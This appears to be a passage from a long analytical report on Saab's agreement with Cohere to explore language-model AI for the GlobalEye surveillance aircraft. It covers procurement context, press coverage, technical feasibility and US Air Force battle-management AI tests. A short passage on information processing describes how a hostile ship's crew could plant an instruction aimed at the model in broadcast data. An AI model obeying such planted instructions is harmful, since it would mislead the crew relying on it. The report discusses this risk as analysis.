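Cohere was not the only company to join both sides. The Canadian simulator maker CAE had a teaming agreement with Hanwha and signed another with TKMS in March, as ASDNews' *TKMS and CAE Sign Teaming Agreement* (2026) reports. Joining both sides gives a supplier a chance of work whoever wins. The bidders gain less from it, since neither could use Cohere to stand out once both had it.

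Prime Minister Carney named TKMS the preferred supplier on 6 July 2026, according to PBS's *Canada selects German company to build submarine fleet*. The Prime Minister of Canada says the country aims to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and can turn to Hanwha if the talks fail. Cohere was in both bids, so its involvement cannot explain the result. Hanwha's memorandum has lost most of its purpose for now, although the shipyard work could in principle go ahead without a Canadian order.

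The TKMS agreement became paid work a week before the decision. On 29 June TKMS announced an "eight-figure" contract with Cohere, meaning between 10 and 100 million in a currency it did not specify. Thomas Keupp, the company's chief sales officer, said that "another CPSP MoU" (CPSP is the Canadian Patrol Submarine Project) had become a full contract. In November, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) listed TKMS among the companies that had adopted Cohere's platforms.

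This first contract is for office software, not for a submarine. TKMS is buying North for "internal business purposes", as a group-wide system that helps employees find information and connects its existing software. The executives, however, talked about benefits for crews. Keupp spoke about the "operational efficiency of future crews", repeating a sentence from the January announcement almost word for word, and Cohere's Dave Ferris talked about reducing the mental load on sailors. The companies' wider framework agreement also covers research and product projects, so they may still work on the submarine.

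Bidders submitted their proposals in March and could change them until 29 April, so TKMS signed the contract too late to add it to its bid. It may have promised the contract earlier, or simply wanted the software. TKMS did mention "potential alignment" with the ITB policy, so it hopes for credit. The credit would be small beside what it has promised Canada. TKMS forecasts C$167 billion of economic activity, according to MarineLink's *TKMS Selected as Preferred Supplier for Canadian Patrol Submarine Project* (2026). Even a credit of 100 million euros would be about 0.1 per cent of that, though forecasts of "activity" are a generous measure.

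### What the bidders wanted from Cohere

Cohere says companies sign with it because it has what military customers need. In a brochure for those customers, it advertises models that need little computing power and can run without an internet connection, for faster planning and a clearer picture of events. Some of its customers, such as Fujitsu and STC, had no Canadian contract to win, and it had already partnered with Second Front Systems, an American defence software company. Calian is itself Canadian, so it had little need of a partner's Canadian identity.

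The other explanation for rivals ending up with the same partner is that foreign bidders needed a Canadian AI company to show Ottawa, and Cohere was really the only choice. Nolan names Cohere and the French company Mistral as almost the only prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Reporters who followed the deals lean towards this explanation. Hemmadi called Cohere "an AI of choice for firms trying to sell to the Canadian Armed Forces", noting that the federal government championed it. BetaKit's *Cohere partners with German submarine maker* likewise presents the TKMS agreement as an attempt to get Cohere's AI into Canada's fleet.

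The signings are better explained by Canadian procurement than by the performance of Cohere's models. Four of the five partners had a Canadian contract to win or an obligation to meet, and the tasks they listed are vague enough to suit almost any ship or aircraft. The announcements by Thales, TKMS, Hanwha and Calian include no test results, which a bidder that had chosen Cohere for its performance would have had good reason to publish. The models' ability to run offline doesn't show that they were chosen on technical grounds, because other developers also publish models that anyone can download and run on a disconnected machine.

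Later events suggest that customers want Cohere's software and not only its name. A company that wanted only the name would not need to pay Cohere tens of millions, or even ten million, for software to use across its whole group. The navy's order is stronger evidence, because the navy has no ITB obligation to fill. The navy is not an entirely neutral customer, though, because the federal government said three weeks after Thales announced the order that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

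Both paid jobs are also far removed from combat. Cohere's agents will handle maintenance paperwork for Thales and company documents for TKMS, much like the work they do for a bank. Saab's memorandum concerns the aircraft itself, where a mistake could have much more serious consequences.

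## What Saab and Cohere signed on 23 March 2026

Neither company appears to have published the memorandum. Almost everything public about it comes from Saab's announcement and a remark Saab's chief executive, Micael Johansson, made to a reporter in Ottawa the same day. The announcement is about 250 words long, and about 100 of those are quotations from Johansson and Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang.

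### The announced terms

Saab calls the memorandum "a framework for collaboration" on AI "in support of GlobalEye". The phrase "in support of" is loose enough to cover both software on an operator's console and a program that helps a mechanic on the ground look something up.

Saab describes its agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company, as "directly connected to the GlobalEye opportunity in Canada" and hopes for "high-value industrial cooperation" there, but it doesn't explain the connection. Saab may have planned to put Cohere's software into the aircraft it was offering Canada, or it may have meant to list the work among the economic benefits of the sale, which would not require any AI on the aircraft.

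The agreement "would also serve" other current and future operators. For existing customers, this is only something Saab hopes to offer, because it can't change the software on the Emirati aircraft unless their owner wants it to. Saab also wants to use the resulting technology and skills in its other products, which range from fighter jets to submarines.

The companies will "explore areas such as" mission support, maintenance tools and information processing. Saab does not define these areas, and mission support and information processing overlap considerably. Because the list is introduced with "such as", the companies could add or drop areas without contradicting Saab's announcement.

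Saab is a little more specific about where the software would run. It wants an "on-premises integration into complex secure aerospace environments", but doesn't say whose premises. The software could be on a computer on the aircraft, or on a server at an air base or in Saab's plant in Linköping. The difference matters to engineers because a computer on a business jet has to share power and cooling with the radar and other equipment on board.

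The most concrete item is a set of "initial pilot projects", which Saab says have already been proposed. It does not say how many there are or what they involve. They are meant to "assess potential pathways for cooperation", in line with the programme's current needs. A pilot could therefore serve its purpose by showing the companies that they had no reason to go further.

### What Saab left out

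The memorandum may cover matters that Saab left out of its press release. Companies rarely publish such documents and often agree to keep them confidential, so anyone outside the two companies has to judge the agreement without some basic facts.

Saab gave no price and no minimum spend for either company. It also gave no jobs forecast, which is a little surprising because it linked the agreement to a sale. Saab's wider offer to Canada included 72 Gripen fighters, which could support up to 12,600 Canadian jobs, according to Army Recognition's *Saab and Cohere launch AI upgrade for GlobalEye early warning aircraft*.

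The memorandum has no end date, so outsiders can't tell how long it will stay in force. It also sets no delivery date for any software. If Canada gets its first aircraft in 2037/38, as planned, any model the companies tested in 2026 would be obsolete by then, and Canada would care much more about who supplies the updates than about which model Saab started with.

Saab didn't name a model or a product, whereas TKMS and Calian both chose North. Saab refers only to AI technologies, and Zhang to "enterprise-grade models". The announcement doesn't use the phrase "language model".

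Saab did not claim any exclusive rights. Cohere was already working with both competitors in the submarine contest, and nothing Saab announced would have stopped Cohere from approaching Boeing or L3Harris. Saab is also free to use other AI companies, and it already owns part of one, the German defence company Helsing.

Intellectual property could be the hardest of these questions to settle. If Cohere adapts a model to the GlobalEye using Saab's manuals and recordings of real missions, Cohere would have a claim to the model, Saab to the manuals, and presumably an air force to the recordings. Saab's plan to use the results across its products suggests that it expects at least a licence. The plan leaves open who would own the adapted model and whether Cohere could sell a version to another aircraft maker. The answer matters to Canada because its Defence Industrial Strategy favours foreign partners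 that share intellectual property.

Saab also left open what would happen if Canada bought a different aircraft. "Would also serve" can mean that the work goes ahead for other customers regardless of Canada's decision, or that they benefit only once a Canadian sale has paid for it. Saab's memorandum was more likely than Hanwha's to survive a losing bid, because Saab had other buyers for the same aircraft. Canada's choice of Saab as preferred supplier in May 2026 made the question less urgent, but Canada and Saab still have no contract.

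### Johansson and Zhang

In the announcement, Johansson praised Canada's "outstanding industrial and advanced technology partners" and said that working with companies like Cohere strengthened Saab's supply chain. He did not discuss the AI, which Zhang covered.

Johansson gave more detail to The Canadian Press, in a report carried by rdnewsNOW. He said Saab was looking at "pilot projects we would invest in" to see how Cohere's large language models could help with "information-digestion", first on the GlobalEye and then "in other areas".

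This is the only public indication of who would pay. If Saab funds the pilots, it might earn credit under the ITB policy. However, Johansson named no amount, and his "would" was not a commitment. He also said Saab was "looking at" the pilots, which sounds like an earlier stage than "identified", the word used in the announcement.

"Information-digestion" suggests reading a lot of material and condensing it, which language models do well. The term is narrower than the announcement. Johansson did not mention maintenance, and he did not say that Cohere's models would find or identify targets.

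Zhang promised more, saying the companies would explore how AI could help teams process complex data faster, "increase operational tempo" and "support critical decision making when it matters most". Operational tempo is how fast a military unit can detect something, decide what to do and act, so Zhang was at least inviting readers to think of crews on a mission. But he said only that the companies would "explore" these uses, and a person still has to make the decisions that the software supports. His promise also warrants some caution because he made a similar one about the Thales deal, and the first navy order was for help with paperwork.

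### How reporters described it

The Canadian Press stayed closest to the announcement. It reported that the companies would "explore partnering" on the aircraft, although it called the agreement a deal in its headline.

BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab* reported a plan to explore embedding Cohere's AI in Saab's "GlobalEye offering". That wording is fair, since Saab did write about integration, and an offering can include training and support as well as the aircraft. In a picture caption, BetaKit went further and wrote that the jet "could soon leverage Cohere's AI". BetaKit added the "soon", as Saab gave no date. BetaKit also noted that Saab had not described the pilot projects.

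According to Saab, the agreement commits the companies only to exploring, though Saab also mentions technologies "developed through the partnership", so it expects some development if things go well. Two reports slightly overstate this commitment. In The Logic, Hemmadi wrote that Cohere had signed an agreement "to develop technology" for the GlobalEye, and Maintworld's *Saab And Cohere Partner On Advanced AI For Aerospace Applications* describes a framework for "joint development". Hemmadi also wrote that the tools could help process information in flight. He presents this as a possibility, and it is a sensible guess at what mission support means.

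Army Recognition went furthest, with a headline about an "AI upgrade" for "faster threat detection". Its main claims compare with Saab's wording as follows.

| Claim in the article | Nearest wording in Saab's announcement |
|---|---|
| An AI upgrade for the aircraft | A framework to "explore" AI "in support of GlobalEye" |
| Faster threat detection | Nothing on threats or detection; Zhang hopes to "process complex data faster" |
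| Forecasts of equipment failures | "Maintenance tools" |
| Pilots in real mission conditions | Pilots to "assess potential pathways for cooperation" |
| Software running on board | "On-premises integration" in "secure aerospace environments" |
| A non-binding agreement | Nothing either way |

The article's text is more cautious than its headline. According to the text, the companies want to test and develop applications and do not plan to put them into service immediately.

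"Non-binding" is probably right as well. Saab describes only exploration and assessment, and it would be hard for either company to break a promise to explore. The document's title is not enough to establish this, because Hanwha's memorandum with Algoma Steel was binding.

The claims about detection are much weaker. Army Recognition expects Cohere's AI to classify objects, prioritize the most urgent tracks and merge the sensors' data into a single picture. But the same article describes a "Track Data Fusion Engine" that already combines the GlobalEye's sensor data into unified tracks. If Cohere's AI did this too, it would duplicate or replace part of Saab's own mission system, which neither company has proposed. These passages are poor evidence of what Saab and Cohere agreed, because they read like a general account of what AI might do on a radar aircraft.

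Army Recognition has better support for its conclusion that the agreement adds an industrial partner to Saab's offer, since Saab said much the same.

### Since the announcement

Neither company appears to have said anything publicly about the pilot projects since March, though Saab has had several good opportunities. In comments on the quarter in Saab's *Q2 Interim Report 2026* (2026), published in July, Johansson welcomes Canada's choice of the GlobalEye and mentions test flights of an uncrewed radar aircraft, but does not mention Cohere.

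He did not mention Cohere on the results call that month either, according to Saab's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He told investors that the GlobalEye's sensor data is "digested by AI capabilities", close to his March phrase for what Cohere's models might do. This time he was describing the aircraft Saab already sells, so he was probably talking about its existing software. An investor who remembered the March announcement could easily have mistaken the remark for news of the pilot projects.

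Later in the call, someone asked what Saab gets from its investments in AI companies such as Helsing. Johansson replied that he wanted a "shortcut" to skilled people whose software fits Saab's command and control systems, so that Saab could add AI to its products faster than by building everything itself. He said he was not after a financial return, though Saab's financial investments grew by 5.5 billion kronor in the first half of 2026, mainly because its Helsing shares rose in value.

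The same reasoning would apply to Cohere, but Johansson spoke of the good AI companies in Europe and did not mention Cohere, which is Canadian. The omission proves little, because the question was about shareholdings and Saab has not announced a stake in Cohere.

When Saab announced its term sheet with Canada in September, it did not mention Cohere or AI. It said the coming talks would cover the aircraft's configuration and the participation of Canadian industry, and Cohere could come up under either topic.

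Saab and CAE, the Canadian simulator company, announced a global cooperation agreement in November 2025, and later signed a teaming agreement to pursue the Canadian radar aircraft together. Saab has announced no comparable step with Cohere. It may have a clearer use for CAE, since every new fleet needs simulators and trained crews.

The lack of news does not mean that the pilots have failed or never began. Saab spent 4.4 billion kronor of its own money on research and development in the year to June 2026, so a small software trial could easily go unmentioned in its results. Cohere's defence agreement with TKMS took five and a half months to produce paid work that the companies could announce, and its agreement with Thales took about ten. By early December 2026, Saab and Cohere had gone eight and a half months without announcing any paid work.

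## What a language model could do on the GlobalEye

Saab and Cohere have not disclosed what their pilot projects involve, so outsiders can only work out which uses are technically plausible. Mission support, maintenance tools and information processing, the three areas Saab named, all involve a lot of text, which suits Cohere's models. The radar relies on software very different from language models, as did the fighter that Saab flew with AI in 2025.

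### Radar tracking and the Gripen test

The software that turns radar echoes into tracks often uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts an object's next position, waits for the next echo and then corrects the prediction by part of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the radar is more accurate than the prediction. If the filter predicts a distance of 100 km, the radar measures 100.4 km and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 100.2 km. The filter computes this almost instantly, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

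A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Generating text one token at a time makes it poorly suited to tracking radar targets. A radar that updates 1,000 tracks every ten seconds produces 100 updates a second. At 20 tokens per update, the model would have to write 2,000 tokens a second, more than five times the best speed that VentureBeat reports for Cohere's flagship model.

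In 2025, Saab flew an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing. Centaur learned air combat by reinforcement learning. It tried manoeuvres in a simulator, and the training software adjusted it to favour choices that led to good results. Unlike a language model, which produces sentences, Centaur produces manoeuvres and cues to fire.

Saab (2025) reported three flights, starting on 28 May, in which Centaur took control of a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, it flew against a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off the data from command and control to test how well Centaur performed without it. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project.

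Saab's press release does not name a winner. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programmes, gives the result as "50/50". That is respectable for less than six months' work, but a few engagements can't show which side would usually win.

The slides also list a combined picture from an AEW&C aircraft as a possible input to Centaur. A GlobalEye might therefore one day supply data to such an agent without needing a language model.

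Saab has since trained its own agents and flown them on the Gripen E. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Nilsson considers them ready for operational use once the Swedish customer can absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years". Felstead's *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (2026) reports that Saab is also working on language models to help an agent and its operator communicate. Saab part-owns a computing centre in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia processors.

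So Saab could do some of this work without Cohere's help. It could even use a Cohere model, because Cohere released its flagship, Command A+, in May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially. If the pilots lead to a contract, Saab would mostly pay for Cohere's engineers and for products such as North.

### How a model answers from documents

Cohere says the training data for Command A+ ends on 1 April 2025. The data presumably includes no GlobalEye manuals or secret mission briefs, so the model might produce a fluent guess if a technician asked about either. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. Cohere's product page for Command A, an earlier model, lists RAG among the tasks at which it excels. Cohere also sells two models for the search step, Embed and Rerank.

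Say a technician wants to know why a cooling pump cuts out after landing. A typical system would work like this:

1. In advance, software divides the manuals and fault logs into passages of a few paragraphs, and records the document, page and revision that each one comes from.
2. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
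3. The technician types the question, and the embedding model turns that into a vector as well.
4. The software compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|).
5. A reranking model compares the best few dozen passages with the question more carefully and puts the most useful ones first.
6. The software gives those passages to the language model, together with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.
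7. The model writes an answer and cites a passage for each statement, and the technician opens the cited pages.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show step 4. If the question's vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) and the vector for a passage about pump faults is (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), their cosine is 0.98. A passage about crew meals, with the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), gets 0.27. The system can find the pump passage even if the manual uses "trips" where the technician wrote "cuts out", a match that a simple keyword search would miss.

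Command A+ accepts only 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 240 pages of English. A large aircraft's manuals are many times longer, which rules out the simpler approach of giving the model every manual together. Retrieval also makes updates easy, because a new revision of a manual can replace the old one without anyone retraining the model.

The method can still fail if the search finds the right page of an outdated revision, or if the software has separated a warning from the step it applies to. The model can also cite a real passage that doesn't support its answer. Diagrams are a particular weakness, and an aircraft manual is full of wiring diagrams. Command A+ accepts images, but *Introducing Command A+* (Cohere, 2026) reports a score of only 52.7 per cent on a test of reasoning about charts.

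### Three possible jobs

Each of Saab's three areas has a fairly natural reading.

For mission support, the model could summarise reports and answer the crew's questions, using the mission brief, flight plans, airspace notices, rules of engagement and the crew's own log. An operator back from a break could ask what had happened in the past hour and get a paragraph with links to the log entries. The mission crew commander could ask which areas were closed to fighters after 16:00. They would check each answer against its source. For the rules of engagement, the software should probably just display the rule and leave its interpretation to the commander.

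Omissions are the hardest errors to catch in a summary. A reader can look up a statement to see whether it is false, but has to read the original to notice that something is missing, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

Some of the crew's information exists only as speech. When Bung Tidblom and Jansson showed operators the idea of a written record of a fighter pilot's reports, the operators liked it. Cohere sells a speech recognition model, Transcribe, that could produce such a record, though radio noise, accents and military jargon would make this harder than transcribing a meeting. Translating reports from foreign languages is a more familiar problem. Cohere's Command A+ handles 48 languages, and the company has a separate translation model that covers more than 50.

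A maintenance tool would search manuals and fault logs, as in the pump example. Given a fault code or a technician's description, it would find the relevant procedure and any similar past cases, then draft a list of things to check. The technician would then open the approved manual, follow it and sign for the work. Technicians have to do that anyway, so checking the tool's output adds little work, and there is usually time for it while the aircraft is on the ground.

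The small size of the GlobalEye fleet is another reason to start with search. Software that predicts failures needs many examples of parts wearing out, and the United Arab Emirates, the only current operator, may not want to share its records. A search tool would need only the manuals, so it would be useful from the first day.

Information processing is the most ambitious of the three. The model would combine text reports with messages from the sensors and draft a briefing for headquarters or for a fighter pilot. Ordinary software would turn each track into a line of text with its number, time, position, speed and label, so the model would not need the raw radar data. The same software should also fill in the numbers in the draft, since a language model can miscopy a digit. The surveillance operator would check the draft against the display, and the mission crew commander would approve it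 before anyone sent it.

The text may also come from people who want to mislead the aircraft's crew. Ships broadcast a name and destination that their crews type in, and a hostile crew could type false details or an instruction aimed at the model. Language models sometimes follow instructions in their source material, and developers have no complete defence against this.

### An unidentified track

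In this invented case, a GlobalEye is patrolling off Labrador. At 14:30 its radar shows an aircraft 300 km to the northeast, flying straight towards it at 780 km/h with no transponder signal. The mission system labels it track 417. The crew has three text reports that might explain it:

- Report A, 14:12, from air traffic control: a cargo flight from Iceland to Halifax has lost its transponder after an electrical fault and is continuing to Halifax. Its last position was 530 km northeast of where the GlobalEye is now.
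- Report B, 14:21, from the crew member who runs the signals receivers: a military radar is transmitting on a bearing of 045 degrees, which is northeast.
- Report C, 14:26, from the cargo airline: the flight has turned back to Iceland.

If report A is right, the track is probably the cargo flight. At 780 km/h it would have covered 234 km in those 18 minutes, which puts it almost exactly at track 417. If report C is right, the track is something else, and report B makes a military aircraft look likely. The model receives the reports and a line of text about the track, and drafts this:

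> Track 417 is unidentified. It may be the cargo flight that lost its transponder (report A), but the airline says that flight has turned back (report C). Track 417 is using a military radar (report B). The suggested label is "suspect".

The draft is clear, mentions the disagreement and cites a real report each time, but its third sentence is wrong. Report B gives a direction but no distance, so the radar could be anywhere on a line northeast from the GlobalEye. An operator who read the report and then checked the map would see a navy patrol ship on that line, 120 km away, that carries this type of radar.

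The crew can fly across the line to find out which of the two is transmitting. Five minutes at 720 km/h takes the GlobalEye 60 km to one side, which shifts the direction to the ship by about 27 degrees (arctan 60/120). Track 417 comes 65 km closer in that time, so the direction to it shifts by only about 14 degrees (arctan 60/235). If the direction of the signal has shifted by about 27 degrees, the signal comes from the ship, so the track goes back to "unknown" and somebody asks air traffic control whether the cargo flight turned round.

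A hurried operator might have accepted the label "suspect" because the draft cited a source for everything. The label would then have gone to the operations centre, and the mistake could have lasted a while.

### Getting a model on board

A language model runs at full speed only if all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fit in the processors' memory. Cohere's main models at the time of the Saab agreement had 111 billion parameters, which take up 111 GB at one byte each. The Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 GB of memory, so a model of this size needs at least two. Two H100s have 160 GB, which leaves 49 GB for working memory. The model stores intermediate results there for every token it has read or written, so long documents use more of it.

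Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, almost twice as many as its predecessors. It is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only about 25 billion of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Cohere reduces memory use by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the new model needs about as much memory as its predecessors did at one byte. Cohere reports "virtually no quality degradation", though it didn't test the compressed model on military reports.

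Much smaller models also exist. Cohere's *North Mini Code* describes a model with 30 billion parameters. That model is for programmers, so Saab would need a similar one for reports and manuals.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for parameters | 80 GB processors needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 111 billion | 1 | 111 GB | 2 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 2 | 436 GB | 6 |
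| Command A+ | 218 billion | 1 | 218 GB | 3 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 0.5 | 109 GB | 2 |
| North Mini Code | 30 billion | 1 | 30 GB | 1 |

Two processors take up little room, but they need power. An H100 in a server draws up to 700 watts, so a pair and the computer around them might need 2 kilowatts continuously, about as much as an electric kettle uses while heating. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the aircraft has to remove along with the radar's heat. Data-centre servers also aren't built to withstand years of vibration. A translation model the same size as Command A+ would need a second pair of processors, or the crew would have to switch between the two models.

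Delay is harder to estimate, because Cohere measured its speeds with fairly short prompts on eight B200s, a newer and faster processor than the H100. VentureBeat gives 375 tokens a second for the four-bit version, with the first token after 113 milliseconds. At that rate a 200-word answer takes less than a second. If two H100s managed a fifth of that speed, the answer would take about four seconds. Writing 3,000 tokens of reasoning first would add another 40 seconds, in which a jet at 900 km/h covers 10 km. That delay is acceptable for a briefing but far too slow for guiding a fighter in combat.

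A language model would also need airworthiness approval. According to Nilsson's slides, Centaur needed "no special computers" and went straight into the Gripen's avionics software, and testing and the permit to fly took less than three weeks. It helped that the Gripen E, as AIN notes, keeps its mission software separate from the functions that keep it in the air. Cohere's larger models would almost certainly need new hardware, and an airworthiness authority would want evidence that this hardware can't start a fire, interfere with the radios or overload the power supply. Saab would also have to show that the mission system keeps working if the model crashes.

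Updating the model would require repeating some of this work. A new version can answer an old question differently, so Saab or the air force would have to test it on a fixed set of questions before each release. Adding new documents is easier, and the crew could load them before every flight.

### In the aircraft or on the ground

A server at an air base avoids most of these problems. It can hold a bigger model, technicians can replace it in an afternoon, and one machine can serve several aircraft. The aircraft would need only a slow link to it. A 300-word report is about 14,400 bits, which a 9,600-bit-per-second connection can send in a second and a half. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, adds about half a second to each question and answer.

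But jamming can cut the link, and a crew hiding with its radar off may not want to transmit questions. In both cases, the crew can still use a model that runs on board. Cohere has the same problem with submarines, whose crews often have limited bandwidth, according to Vanguard Canada, although computers are easier to cool on a submarine because it is surrounded by seawater.

A model on board the aircraft would come with a searchable library of secret documents, and the crew would need a quick way to erase the library in case the aircraft crashes or lands in the wrong country. A ground server is easier to guard, but it might hold material from many missions and several allies. If the model draws on all of it, a detail that Canada may share only with the United States could end up in a summary for all of NATO. The software would have to filter documents by who will receive the answer as well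 as by who is asking.

An air force could run language models both on the ground and on the aircraft. Technicians work on the ground, and the crew studies the mission brief before take-off, so a ground server could handle both jobs with no change to the aircraft. In flight, the crew could use a smaller onboard model with only the documents for that mission, and the larger model on the ground whenever the link allowed. If Saab wants quick results from a pilot project, maintenance search is the easiest place to start. In-flight briefing, which Zhang's talk of "operational tempo" suggests, would need new hardware, new approvals and a crew with time to check what the model wrote.

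## Tests of AI that advises air controllers, and the rules for its use

Saab and Cohere have published no test of Cohere's models on the GlobalEye, and they have not disclosed what their pilot projects would measure. The closest public evidence comes from the US Air Force, which has tested AI with air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft from a radar picture much as a GlobalEye crew does. In each of these experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside battle managers, who try them in simulated combat.

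### The DASH experiments

The Air Force held three of these experiments in 2025 and at least two more by July 2026. MASH, one of the later experiments, chained together the kinds of tools used in the first three. The official results follow.

| Experiment | Task for the software | Speed | Quality | Canadians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with humans | Battle managers took part |
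| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans | None mentioned |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, humans 48% | Operators took part |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures | Four unnamed allies observed |
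| DASH, July 2026 | Suggest actions and plan | No figures | No figures | None mentioned |

In the first experiment, four companies and a military coding team built tools that suggested how to respond to something on the map, such as attacking it, rescuing it or sending it supplies. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. But the run without the software came first, so part of the gain may be due to practice. Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, does not give the number of participants or the error rate.

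The second experiment involved choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to above 90 per cent.

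Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more reserved when he spoke to reporters that September. People had produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the AI's rate at 400 times the human one, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as not allowing for the right sensor in particular weather. An officer has to know a fair amount about sensors to catch that kind of mistake.

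The third experiment produced the most striking numbers. Software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. The comparison of 97 per cent with 48 comes from Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It sets the best tool against the humans, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. (Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, described the recommendations as "up to 90% faster". Going from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95 per cent.)

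Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which the humans tended to forget under pressure. The company that made the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use.

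So the 48 per cent is a poor measure of how well a trained crew does familiar work, and the 97 per cent depended on preparation that nobody has time for when a new report arrives in flight. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or made-up statements, during the experiment, but he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

MASH tested whether different companies' tools could work in sequence, where errors can add up. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a task which had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now left time for four or five more. The article gives no error rate alongside his statement, and his team had also had a week's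 practice by then. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The latest experiment took place in July, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario, but doesn't say how the software responded. Such a change would be a good test for a language model on the GlobalEye, because the model might keep quoting the old rules.

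The people in these experiments closely match a GlobalEye crew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, came from a squadron that flies the E-3. She called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The software is a weaker match. The Air Force has not said which companies took part in DASH 3, so Cohere may or may not have been among them, or how many of the tools used language models. The tools mostly planned what to do next, whereas a GlobalEye crew first has to work out what it is looking at. The experiments also took place on the ground, with the developers in the room to fix problems. They show that software can help battle managers plan faster, but they are much weaker evidence that a language model could give a crew a reliable account of an unidentified aircraft.

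### Errors in summaries and trust in machines

Research on AI summaries tests something closer to what Cohere's models would do. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models with the originals. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times as high. Models still overgeneralised when asked to be accurate.

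Those models are old by now, and scientific papers differ from radar reports. But the draft about track 417 also turned a cautious report into a definite claim. Saab would need to count such errors on real reports, using the exact model it planned to install.

An operator is supposed to catch such errors. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence "automation bias". In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it didn't point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

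The participants were students, and a trained crew may be more sceptical. But Bung Tidblom and Jansson noted that GlobalEye operators watch a track less closely once it has a label, so training doesn't remove the problem. A language model adds another difficulty because it writes wrong sentences as fluently as right ones.

### Why faster advice need not mean better decisions

An officer has to read the options that the software writes. In DASH 2 the two fastest companies produced about 300 solutions per problem. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 50 minutes, and ten seconds is little time to notice that a plan relies on the wrong sensor. The software could rank the solutions and show only the top three, but the officer would then depend on the ranking, where mistakes are harder to see than in a plan.

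People under time pressure may approve a machine's recommendations without checking them. An essay by Nishtha Gupta, a public policy student, in Policy Options (2025) gives the example of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds approving each strike, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Gupta argues for a "right to hesitation", meaning time to deliberate before using force. Lavender did a very different job from anything Saab has proposed, but the example shows that human approval may be a weak safeguard when people have no time to check.

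Crews without AI also make deadly mistakes. Reevely (2026) recalls in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* that in 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking jet, and some of them reported that it was descending when the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. In 2020 Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after misidentifying it too.

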